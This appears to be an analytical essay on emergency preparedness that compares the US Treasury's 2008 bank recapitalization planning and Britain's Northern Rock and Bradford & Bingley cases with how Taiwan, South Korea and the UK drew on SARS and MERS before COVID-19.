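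Phillip Swagel, the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy during the crisis, gives an inside account in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that he admits readers will find defensive. As early as 2006, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. They considered scenarios that included the failure of a major institution, and sketched broad responses. But until Bear Stearns collapsed, the Treasury had not contemplated spending public money on the financial sector. One lesson officials drew from the collapse was that they needed contingency plans in case things got worse.

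Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo of options that went through more than a dozen versions in March and April, with comments from the Federal Reserve. In April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they went with Paulson to present it to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman. They called it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", after a fire alarm kept behind glass for emergencies. A discussion draft from Brookings (2018) dates Paulson's request for such work to February. If that is right, officials had begun before the warning from Bear Stearns, which only made the work urgent.

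Outside economists expected US financial institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities. The memo outlined a possible $500 billion government fund and four ways to use it. The table lists the arguments Swagel gave for and against each option in 2009, when he knew how the crisis had unfolded.

| Option | For | Against | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy troubled mortgage assets | Makes the assets easier to sell and value; adds some capital if the program raises their price | Adds little capital per dollar; slow and complicated | Main purpose of the October 2008 law, but the Treasury canceled the auctions |
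| Insure the assets | Politically easier, because the cost is hard to see | Insurance sold too cheaply is a hidden subsidy, much like overpaying for assets | Treasury and Federal Reserve insured some assets of Citigroup and Bank of America |
| Buy shares in banks | Adds the most capital per dollar | Makes the government part-owner of banks; unacceptable to Congress | Became the main measure from October 13 |
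| Refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee | Improves the assets themselves and may prevent foreclosures | Rewards borrowers whom voters saw as irresponsible; lenders resist reducing what borrowers owe | A smaller program, enacted in July, refinanced few loans |

### Why the Treasury did not ask for the power

All four options required an act of Congress, and the Treasury decided not to seek one. In April 2008 the economy was still growing, and households were only beginning to receive the tax rebates meant to support it. Democrats controlled Congress and distrusted the Bush administration. Swagel writes that it was "unimaginable" that Congress would give the Treasury secretary such a fund, and even less likely that it would create one to hold in reserve. Paulson and Bernanke would first have to declare that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then "it could well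 be too late."

In Kingdon's terms, the memo was a finished solution waiting for a policy window. But the conditions that would open the window would also use up the time for acting. Asking early carried another risk, which Swagel does not dwell on. Investors would have taken a request for $500 billion to rescue banks as a sign that the Treasury expected banks to fail.

The government also felt less pressure to act than it had in March. On March 17 the Federal Reserve announced a program of loans to investment banks, and Treasury officials thought this removed the danger of another sudden collapse. Conditions appeared to improve for several months.

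Swagel's argument is persuasive for a fund of that size, but Congress did grant emergency powers that summer for a narrower purpose. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies with $5 trillion in liabilities, came under severe pressure in July. On July 13 Paulson asked Congress to let the Treasury lend them money and buy their shares, and to let their regulator take control of them. President Bush signed the law 17 days after the request. Paulson had hoped that merely having these powers would calm investors, but it didn't, and on September 7 the regulator took control of both companies, sooner than anyone had expected.

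So Congress would authorize measures before a collapse if the danger was visible and the companies were few. The comparison with banks is imperfect, since investors had long assumed that the government stood behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Still, after Bear Stearns collapsed, the Treasury could have requested something smaller than a $500 billion fund, such as a legal procedure for winding down an investment bank. According to Swagel, commentators discussed the lack of such a procedure extensively after that collapse.

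### From Lehman's failure to the $700 billion law

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Paulson and Bernanke maintained that they had no legal authority to save it, because the Treasury had no money for the purpose and the Federal Reserve could lend but not supply capital. Swagel agrees that a loan would not have saved Lehman. But he concedes that the Federal Reserve could in principle have lent against the firm's remaining good assets, which might have allowed time for a more orderly closure.

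Officials also believed that investors had had time to prepare for such a failure in the six months since Bear Stearns, but they were wrong, particularly about foreign investors. They did not foresee that Lehman's debts would bring down the Reserve Fund, a money market fund. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat them much like bank accounts. Savers withdrew about $200 billion from them between September 5 and 19, and the funds stopped buying the short-term debt that large companies use to pay wages and suppliers.

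The memo dealt with banks that were short of capital, so it offered little help with a run on money market funds. The Treasury improvised, and on September 19 it announced a guarantee for the funds, backed by emergency money it already controlled. Banks complained that the guarantee gave their competitors an unfair advantage, and Swagel thought the complaint was reasonable. By then the Federal Reserve had used its existing lending powers to rescue the insurance company AIG.

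For the banks, Treasury and Federal Reserve staff went back to the options from the spring. On September 18 Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that they needed authority to buy troubled assets. Two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund. A clause barring any court or agency from reviewing the secretary's decisions caused an uproar. Swagel writes that the proposal was only a starting point for negotiation, but he considers its brevity a mistake.

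The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. Congress passed an amended version, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, on October 3. The act created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, released the money in stages, and added a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel.

The law took 15 days to pass after the first meeting with congressional leaders. That is fast for Congress, but the way officials got it passed probably did some harm. To win votes, Paulson and Bernanke had to say publicly that the economy was in grave danger, and the public then saw Congress initially reject the remedy. Swagel believes this contributed to the sudden halt in spending that autumn, though he leaves the size of the effect to later research and thinks spending would probably have halted anyway.

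### From buying assets to buying shares

Conditions kept getting worse after the law passed. The Dow Jones share index fell 18 percent in a week. The extra interest that banks charged each other for one-month loans, a common measure of distrust, rose from about 2.5 percentage points to nearly 3.5. Paulson disliked government owning banks, but he decided to inject capital into them.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $4 billion in capital. If the Treasury buys $4 billion of its mortgage securities at the value in the bank's accounts, the bank exchanges securities for cash and still has $4 billion in capital. If the Treasury buys $4 billion of new shares instead, the bank's capital doubles, and it can survive twice the loss. Asset purchases add capital only if they raise the price of the assets. Swagel argues that announcing a program would be enough to raise prices, without the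 Treasury overpaying, but the effect on capital would still be much smaller than that of buying shares.

Academic economists had recommended from the start that the government put capital into the banks. Swagel replies that no House Republican would have voted for a bill that looked like nationalizing the banks, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. He insists that Paulson meant to buy assets and did not mislead Congress. But even the three-page version of the proposal allowed the Treasury to buy shares in companies that issued mortgages, so it left room for both asset purchases and capital injections.

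The Treasury still had no power to make a healthy bank accept government money. Swagel suggests that academics who write that the government should "force" banks to do something should next cite the law that allows it. Participation was voluntary, so the Treasury had to make its offer attractive. It asked for a dividend of 5 percent, rising to 9 percent after five years, and got worse terms than the investor Warren Buffett had obtained from Goldman Sachs. The lack of legal power therefore affected what taxpayers received as well as how fast the Treasury could act.

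On October 13 the heads of the nine largest banks met Paulson at the Treasury and accepted the capital. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, guaranteed new bank debt at the same time. The extra interest on loans between banks then fell to about 1 percentage point, still twice its level before Lehman failed, but it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the capital and how much to the guarantee. By late January 2009 the Treasury had put $194 billion into 317 institutions, and Brookings (2018) puts the eventual number of institutions at nearly 700.

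The auctions for buying assets were almost ready by late October. The Treasury estimated that it needed to spend at least $200 billion to make a difference, but expected to buy only $5 billion to $10 billion a month once the system was running. Even at the faster rate, spending $200 billion would have taken at least 20 months. On November 12 Paulson announced that the Treasury would not buy the assets.

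### Whether the memo sped up the response

The memo probably saved some time in September. Staff at both institutions had already debated the four options, which Swagel describes as "familiar" by the time officials returned to them on September 17. The Treasury sent its proposal to Congress three days later. Without the earlier work, the Treasury might have needed several more days to settle on a request, or asked for something less useful.

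Most of the time went on steps that the memo had not prepared. Congress considered the law for fifteen days, and a list of options could not have shortened that by much. The three-page request suggests that the Treasury did not have a fuller bill ready, one with oversight provisions that Congress might have accepted sooner.

The option the Treasury eventually used was also far from finished. Staff had planned to invest alongside private investors, but by October there were hardly any. They had to write terms for the Treasury to invest alone, and Swagel says they went from near the beginning to finished terms in four days, from October 9 to 13. If finished terms had existed on October 3, and Paulson had been willing to use them, the Treasury could have acted up to 10 days sooner. Those 10 days included the week the Dow fell 18 percent.

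Britain provides a rough comparison. According to the National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009), British authorities began planning support for the whole banking system only in late September 2008. They announced new capital for banks and a guarantee of bank borrowing on October 8, five days before the American scheme, although the US Treasury had been considering similar measures since spring. The British government could rely on a majority in Parliament and had far fewer banks to deal with, so the comparison does not show that the memo was useless, but it does suggest that an outline written in April did not determine how quickly governments acted in October.

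The memo did not provide a lasting strategy either. In April 2009, six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) again asked a question from its first report: "What is Treasury's strategy?" Swagel himself describes the Treasury as chronically disorganized and poor at explaining its decisions. His account is the main evidence for the memo's value, and he helped write the memo.

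### What the British exercises had found

Northern Rock ran into trouble a year before Lehman failed. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, shared responsibility for financial stability in Britain. From 2004 they held joint exercises on subjects ranging from a cyberattack to a flu pandemic.

One of the earliest exercises simulated a major financial institution running short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the report on the exercise noted that officials had given little thought to how they would deal with an insolvent firm whose failure could endanger others, or to who would be in charge. It adds that in 2005 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority concluded that existing law allowed them only to bail out such a firm or let it fail,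 and that these options would not be enough in a crisis.

Britain needed a special resolution regime, a set of legal powers for taking over a failing bank while keeping insured deposits safe and available. Work on one did not follow, because the Treasury gave priority to other crisis planning while the economy was doing well. Its financial stability team had a senior civil servant and 16 officials. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the three bodies decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks, and in May 2007 they agreed to prepare a consultation document.

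The run on Northern Rock began four months later. Officials published a discussion paper in October 2007 and their first consultation in January 2008, and the law took effect in February 2009. The project therefore took about two years, even with a crisis to speed it up. If officials had started after the 2004 exercise and worked at the same pace, they would probably have finished before the run, but a start in late 2005 might have been too late.

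The exercises had exposed a serious gap three years before it mattered, but nobody had a deadline for closing it. The National Audit Office later recommended that each exercise lead to an action plan with deadlines and regular progress reviews. Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the case, said "The Treasury must never again be so ill-prepared" in the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

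### The run on Northern Rock

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with more than £100 billion in assets. It relied heavily on borrowing from other financial institutions, which became difficult in August 2007 when losses on American mortgages made banks wary of lending to each other. The company asked the Bank of England for help.

*The run on the Rock*, the Treasury Committee's Fifth Report, published in January 2008, gives the timing. The BBC broke the news of the emergency support at 8:30 p.m. on Thursday, September 13. Officials settled the terms overnight and announced them at 7:00 a.m. on Friday. Queues formed outside branches that day, the website collapsed, and Britain had its first bank run since Victorian times.

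Depositors withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of the total, in three days. On Monday, September 17, the Treasury announced that it would guarantee their savings. It needed no new law to do so, but the Treasury Committee found that senior officials at the three bodies had failed to plan the announcement in advance. The committee also thought that they had taken days to complete the emergency loan after deciding on it, when they should have taken hours. The guarantee ended the queues but did not fully restore confidence, and depositors withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The guarantees eventually covered up to £51 billion of the company's liabilities.

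A resolution law would not necessarily have prevented the run. The committee held the company's directors mainly responsible, for what it called a reckless business model, and found that the FSA had failed as a regulator. Under the deposit insurance of the time, small savers could lose part of their money if a bank closed, so it made sense for them to withdraw it. A law allowing the authorities to transfer deposits to another bank over the weekend would have helped mainly by giving the authorities an alternative to an open-ended guarantee.

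Instead, the Treasury spent late September comparing poor options. Ordinary insolvency law treated depositors like any other creditors, so they would have gone without their savings for months, and the Treasury estimated that taxpayers would lose between £2 billion and £10 billion. Winding the bank down gradually was impractical because Northern Rock closed accounts by hand. Repaying everyone would have taken up to 12 weeks, and the bank expected errors in a quarter of cases. Nationalization would have given the government control, but no law permitted it, and none had been drafted.

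The Treasury assigned a team that month to work on nationalization as a fallback and looked for a private buyer. No buyer offered acceptable terms. On February 17, 2008, the government announced that it would nationalize the company. Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act by February 21, and the Treasury took ownership the next day.

Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, later told members of Parliament that there had been "five months of drift" after the run, which made a loss likely (City AM, *Treasury official regrets slow Northern Rock nationalisation*). The missing law explains only part of the delay, since Parliament passed it in four days once the government asked. The Treasury had wanted a private sale, and the National Audit Office considered the Treasury's analysis of the options sound. But ministers had no alternative to a sale ready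 during the first weeks, which may have weakened their position with bidders.

### Bradford & Bingley and the laws of 2008 and 2009

The 2008 act also applied to other banks, and the Treasury needed it again within months. Bradford & Bingley, a mortgage bank with about three million savings accounts, lost the confidence of investors in September 2008. On Saturday, September 27, the FSA declared it in default. By Monday the authorities had sold its savings accounts and branches to Abbey, a subsidiary of the Spanish bank Santander, and nationalized the rest.

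The same Treasury had taken five months over Northern Rock. The National Audit Office called the new powers crucial to the Treasury's speed with Bradford & Bingley, but officials had also been watching the bank, had planned what to do and had looked into possible buyers. They had gained experience from Northern Rock, and the number of staff working on financial stability was growing, from about 20 in February 2008 to nearly 120 by May 2009. The case is therefore clearer evidence for preparation in general than for the new legal powers alone.

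Preparing for particular banks to fail did not show officials how far the crisis would spread. They had known about weaknesses at HBOS, the largest mortgage lender, since autumn 2007 and had begun planning for its failure by March 2008. But at the start of October 2008, internal Treasury papers described the capital of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) as reasonably strong. Within days RBS needed emergency loans. Combined support for the two banks peaked at more than £60 billion.

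The permanent law, the Banking Act, took longer. The Bank of England, HM Treasury and the FSA consulted on the resolution regime in July 2008, in *Financial stability and depositor protection* (2008), and the Act became law in February 2009. The authorities first used the regime for Dunfermline Building Society, nearly five years after the exercise that identified the gap, as the government's response to the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Dunfermline Building Society* (2009) confirms.

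### A drafted option and the power to use it

The American and British cases include measures for which officials had a prepared option, decision authority, both or neither.

| Measure | Worked out beforehand? | Legal power beforehand? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of Northern Rock's deposits | No | Yes | 3 days from the start of the run |
| US guarantee of money market funds | No | Yes | 4 days from Lehman's failure |
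| US capital for banks | In outline | No | 28 days from Lehman's failure |
| Nationalization of Northern Rock | No | No | 161 days from the start of the run |
| Takeover and partial sale of Bradford & Bingley | Yes | Yes | 2 days from the declaration of default |

These times are not strictly comparable, because the authorities chose when to declare Bradford & Bingley in default, and nationalizing a bank is harder than announcing a guarantee. Still, officials who already had the power to act did so within days, even without a plan, while those who had an outline but lacked the power needed weeks. But without a plan, both guarantees were improvised, blunt measures that exposed taxpayers to large risks, and the American one had side effects that nobody had thought through.

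A missing power matters less if a legislature can grant it quickly. The British government could get a law through Parliament in four days, so a complete draft bill would have been almost as useful as an existing law for nationalizing Northern Rock. It would still have been too slow for the run on the bank, which was over in three days. In the United States, a draft bill could have shortened the negotiations but could not have guaranteed the votes.

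A government may also have some of the legal powers it needs without the others. The October 2008 law gave the Treasury the authority and money to buy assets, but no way to compel banks to take part. Because Congress had not restricted the Treasury to one method, Paulson could change course within days when buying assets looked too slow. Yet the attempt to make the secretary's decisions exempt from court review nearly discredited the proposal. Legislators are understandably reluctant to grant broad powers before an emergency, which is also an obstacle to the emergency powers now proposed for AI. Limits on duration, money and secrecy may make such powers easier to accept, but each limit could rule out the measure that the next crisis requires.

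Even with the law in place, officials have to keep their plans current and retain experienced staff. Members of Parliament were still unsatisfied in 2015, according to the UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash*. They wanted the Treasury to plan for a wider range of crises, including ones that begin outside finance, and to rehearse for them with the Bank of England and the new financial regulator.

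## From SARS and MERS to COVID-19: who used the earlier outbreaks

Two other coronaviruses caused deadly outbreaks before COVID-19. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) emerged in southern China in late 2002 and killed 774 of the roughly 8,100 people known to have caught it. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012, and in 2015 a single traveler brought it to South Korea, where 38 people died. COVID-19 has killed an estimated 22 million people. The worldwide figures come from *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic.

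SARS and MERS were warning shots for every country. They showed that a new coronavirus could pass from person to person and kill a large share of the people it infected. Governments then had years to prepare. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed both among the diseases that most urgently needed research. Taiwan and South Korea, where people had died, rewrote their laws and built new systems. The UK, which had one confirmed case of SARS, held exercises but left much of the follow-up undone.

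The warnings were imperfect, because infection without symptoms was rare in SARS but common in COVID-19. A country that simply repeated its SARS response would have missed many people carrying the new virus, because fever checks that would find most SARS patients would not detect people without a fever.

### Taiwan after SARS

Taiwan amended its Communicable Disease Control Act after SARS. The act gives government agencies wide powers in an epidemic and was the main legal basis for Taiwan's measures in 2020, according to *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*. Taiwan also created a command structure that could direct several ministries at once and installed infrared thermometers at every airport to detect passengers with fever.

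On December 31, 2019, China reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia to the WHO. The same day, Taiwan's disease control agency began health checks on board flights from Wuhan. From January 5 it screened for 26 viruses, including SARS and MERS, in anyone with a fever or respiratory infection who had been in Wuhan in the previous 14 days. *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* gives these dates. The agency did not yet know whether the disease could spread between people, but checking a few flights cost little, and under the cost-loss rule a cheap measure is worth taking on weak evidence.

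Taiwan strengthened its measures as the evidence grew. On January 15 the agency put the new disease in the same legal category as MERS and Ebola. On January 20 it activated the Central Epidemic Command Center, which took charge of the response across government, and Taiwan confirmed its first imported case the next day, according to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*. On February 7 the government barred foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. Taiwanese residents returning from the mainland had to quarantine at home for 14 days, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*.

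In Taiwan, hospitals, clinics and pharmacies could look up a patient's travel history. *General thoracic surgery services across Asia during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* describes how the disease control agency took control of the supply of masks and hospital isolation rooms. From February 3, people could obtain masks through a national system that recorded each buyer's name. Officials set up that system during the emergency, so Taiwan's readiness consisted partly of legal powers and a chain of command that let them improvise quickly. The command center coordinated more than 100 actions in its first 50 days.

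By June 6, 2020, Taiwan had recorded 440 cases, most of them imported, and seven deaths. Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2020) report in *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* that it had found no local case since April 13. It managed this without a national lockdown. *Reimagining the Administrative State*, a work of legal scholarship, describes Taiwan's methods as largely effective and popular, but warns that treating an epidemic as a matter of national security could do lasting damage to the rule of law.

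### South Korea after MERS

South Korea was badly unprepared for MERS. The first patient, a 68-year-old man who had returned from the Middle East, went from one clinic or hospital to another for about ten days before anyone diagnosed him, according to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases*. The government announced the case on May 20, 2015. The outbreak reached 186 cases and 38 deaths, and 44 percent of the cases were patients who had caught the virus in a hospital. It also cost the country $2.6 billion in tourism, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*.

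MERS was not on South Korea's legal list of infectious diseases when doctors confirmed the first patients. *Infectious disease-related laws* records that state auditors later found officials had started their investigation late and ended it too early. Testing was also a bottleneck. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains that the national disease agency ran every test itself until May 30, when 17 local government laboratories joined in. Commercial laboratories and hospitals followed in the first week of June, when the number of new cases was already falling. No test had official approval, so these laboratories had to use products sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which were reliable.

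*COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) lists the new laws that the National Assembly and the government introduced after the outbreak. They provided for 30 epidemic investigators at the health ministry, let officials compel testing and designate quarantine sites, and granted paid leave to people in quarantine. Hospitals that treated infectious patients could claim compensation. The government also had to publish the places that patients had visited.

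The disease agency and the drug regulator created an emergency approval procedure that lets laboratories temporarily use an unlicensed test during a crisis. They first used it in 2016, after the WHO declared an emergency over the Zika virus. Approving the tests and recruiting private laboratories took about 60 days. The agencies had therefore already carried out the whole procedure before COVID-19 arrived.

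South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on January 20, 2020. The disease agency immediately gave its testing method to local government laboratories, which together could test up to 2,000 people a day. After only four cases, the agency decided to bring in private laboratories. It invited manufacturers to submit tests on January 28 and published its own method the next day for them to use as a reference. The regulator approved the first test on February 4. Forty-seven medical institutions that had completed training and passed a proficiency check began testing on February 7, ten days after the invitation. National capacity rose to 20,000 tests a day.

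Eleven days later the agency reported its 31st case, which was linked to a church in the city of Daegu, and it soon set out to test about 9,000 church members there. Testing them would have taken the whole country's capacity for four and a half days at 2,000 tests a day, but it took the equivalent of less than half a day at 20,000. If approval and recruitment had taken 60 days, as they did for Zika, private laboratories would have started testing on March 28, more than five weeks after the church cluster came to light, and the Daegu wave had passed by early April.

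Park and colleagues work for the disease agency, so they are assessing their own employer, but the dates are documented. They acknowledge that ten days was possible because the COVID-19 test used the same laboratory technique as the Zika test and South Korean companies could manufacture it. They expect a test for a completely new kind of pathogen to take longer.

They also doubt that a fixed number of cases can serve as the trigger for expanding tests. When mpox reached South Korea, the agency kept testing in government laboratories because it did not expect demand to surge. That decision relied on expert judgment about how the virus spreads and how frightened people would be. This is a fair objection to purely numerical thresholds, but relying on judgment requires officials who are willing to act on it early, as they were after four cases.

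By the end of June 2020 South Korea had carried out about 2.5 million tests and found 12,799 cases. One drawback was the loss of privacy, since the authorities published patients' movements. Later amendments restricted publication to essential information and required officials to delete it once it had served its purpose.

### Exercise Alice and the lessons of MERS in Britain

In January 2016 Sally Davies, the chief medical officer for England, ordered a MERS exercise because of the outbreak in South Korea. She explained this in her letter to participants, which set the exercise for February 15 (Davies, 2016). The scenario in Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) begins with a group of 60 people returning from Saudi Arabia. Three of them go to different hospitals with what looks like flu, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

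Participants spent much of the day on quarantine. They never agreed on whether the state could or should force healthy people to isolate, and they wanted to know how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a plan for scaling up tests.

The Department of Health was supposed to assign each action to someone, but Hallett found that it never did. Its most senior civil servant told her the department had partly completed some of the actions. It did not finish the briefing paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine. The department had also begun to study quarantine in East Asia, but by September 2016 it had paused this to reduce its workload.

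The table compares what the two countries had in place when COVID-19 began, using the evidence in Hallett and in Shin and Ki.

| Problem | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Too few laboratories to test many people | Emergency approval of new tests, and regular cooperation with private laboratories | No expansion of laboratory capacity, despite the action from Exercise Alice |
| Quarantine for thousands of contacts | Law on quarantine sites, with paid leave | No completed plan |
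| Tracing contacts | Ministry investigators, and a law on publishing patients' movements | A system designed for a few hundred cases at most |
| Isolation beds | Spare capacity built after MERS | Four new centers for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each |

Some of these gaps would have been expensive to close, but the briefing paper would have cost almost nothing and might have changed what officials thought possible. In September 2020 the department concluded that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry that the UK might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from other countries. Nobody can test that claim, and the paper could have helped only if officials had read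 it.

Few people outside the health service could have pressed for the work. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to support people in isolation, did not learn until 2022 that Exercise Alice had taken place.

### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

Exercise Cygnus was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part from October 18 to 20, 2016. They worked from their usual offices where possible and attended simulated meetings of the government's emergency committee. The scenario was the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published report on the exercise, concluded that the country's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Some organizations had no written plan and relied on what staff remembered of the mild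 2009 influenza pandemic. Others had written plans shortly before the exercise but had not trained anyone to use them.

The report listed 22 lessons. Like the officials who had rehearsed a bank failure in 2004, those responsible knew about serious gaps more than three years before those gaps mattered. By June 2020 they had fully addressed eight of the lessons, partly addressed six, and were still working on the other eight, according to a government review released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

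The review counts eight lessons as complete, including two on how hospitals would expand care and choose whom to treat. It counts those two because officials had written two internal briefing papers, but NHS England was still drafting the guidance that hospitals would use. The first of the exercise's main recommendations was for a single account of who does what in a pandemic, but officials had not written one. They had intended to write it last, then paused the work to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

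In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), the government defended its record, saying it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. It was right about one important result, the Pandemic Influenza Bill that officials drafted after Cygnus and that became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The draft bill gave the government a prepared option with the legal text already written, which the US Treasury lacked in 2008. The rest of the defense holds only if starting work on a recommendation counts as acting on it.

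The work stalled partly because the groups overseeing it stopped meeting. Prime Minister Theresa May chaired a discussion of Cygnus in February 2017, but the ministerial committee that held it never met again. The board that officials set up to carry out the lessons did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reports that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. Voters also give politicians little credit for averting disasters.

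Through those preparations, departments gained crisis staff and learned how to coordinate, and officials told the auditors that this helped in 2020. But in February and March 2020, a government working group judged that 82 percent of the contingency plans could not meet the demands of a real incident.

### Whether Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

Hallett's best-known conclusion is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only national pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was about influenza. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 percent of those people would die. For the 2020 population of about 67 million, that means

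67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy was meant to help hospitals, mortuaries and public services get through such a disaster. It assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading and included little about how to try. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this assumption was a bigger error than preparing for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a document he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for failing to have its flaws examined. But the evidence from the exercises supports his point. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its fictional pandemic, so participants could not practice stopping the virus early. At the meeting in February 2017, ministers asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission and on pandemics with different characteristics. Neither request appeared in the board's plan two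 months later.

Officials had planned separately for dangerous diseases such as Ebola and MERS. They intended to trace and isolate every case, but expected very few. The 2017 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's risk assessment, estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people and a new infectious disease up to 100. Each plan was consistent with its own assumptions, but COVID-19 spread as widely as influenza, and controlling it required tracing and isolation, which officials had planned only for small numbers. Hallett concluded that COVID-19 fell into the gap between the two plans, and said that she had received no adequate explanation for that gap.

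The planners' focus on influenza was reasonable, since it was and remains the most predictable pandemic threat. The Cabinet Office told the National Audit Office that scientists had considered a disease like COVID-19 less likely than the two kinds the government prepared for, and many other countries had also concentrated on influenza. Hallett accepts that nobody could have expected the UK to be fully prepared for a previously unknown virus on this scale.

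Some of the preparations were useful anyway. Public Health England adapted its procedure for studying the first few hundred cases of a new infection, and its contact tracers worked until March 16, 2020, when there were too many infections for them to trace. The stockpile of protective equipment also helped, although it was far too small for the demand.

A government cannot write a plan for every virus. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the inquiry that it should instead maintain general capabilities, such as laboratories that can switch to a new test. South Korea's emergency approval was one such capability. Officials created it because of MERS, first used it for Zika, and then used it for COVID-19. But general capabilities are easy to cut, and it is not obvious when they will be used. Between 2009 and January 2020 the UK committed only about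 £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic began, while its spending on COVID-19 will probably exceed £376 billion.

### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, two months before the first reports from Wuhan, the first Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness and the UK second. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and Johns Hopkins University produced the index, which scored countries in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding rapidly, complying with international norms, health system capacity, and overall vulnerability to biological threats. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that the epidemic was the scores' first real test, and that most published attempts to check them against it found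 that they did not predict how well countries fared. The United States recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths.

One of those attempts compared the scores with deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. The correlation was 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths. The WHO's evaluation of countries' preparedness did no better, with a correlation of 0.37, according to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*. The two sets of scores agreed closely, so a government could not have found the problem by comparing them.

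The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also depends on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, which accounts for about 30 percent of the differences in death rates between these countries.

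Several things could explain the reversal even if the index doesn't predict outcomes well. Wealthy countries with busy airports probably had earlier outbreaks and counted deaths more completely, which would make them look worse in the spring of 2020. They also got vaccines first, so they would look better in 2021. Since wealthy countries tend to score well, the index may partly have measured wealth. The sample was also small enough for a few countries to change the result.

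A general score doesn't show what a country is ready for. Hallett points out that the UK was prepared to carry out its 2011 strategy. The government virtually abandoned that strategy when COVID-19 arrived. A score also cannot show whether leaders will use the laboratories and powers they have. Taiwan activated its command center before its first confirmed case, but a list of its assets in 2019 could not have guaranteed that it would.

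### Other reasons Taiwan and South Korea did better

Taiwan is an island, as is most of the UK, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so geography made border control easier for all three. But only Taiwan was ready to use that advantage at once. Hallett found that in January 2020 the UK had no framework for weighing the costs and benefits of different border measures. Being close to China put Taiwan and South Korea at greater risk of early cases, but it may also have helped them by making them more alert.

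Both governments combined border control with testing, tracing and quarantine, so it is hard to tell how much border control achieved on its own. Expert witnesses told Hallett that these measures together might contain a virus like COVID-19 until a vaccine arrives, which does not show that any one of them would have worked alone.

Public attitudes also mattered. Many South Koreans already wore masks against dust and air pollution, and *The Evolution of Vigilance* suggests that painful memories of MERS made people more willing to follow health advice. A country that has only read about another country's outbreak can copy the laboratories and legal powers, but it can't create such memories by law, so it will probably get less cooperation from the public.

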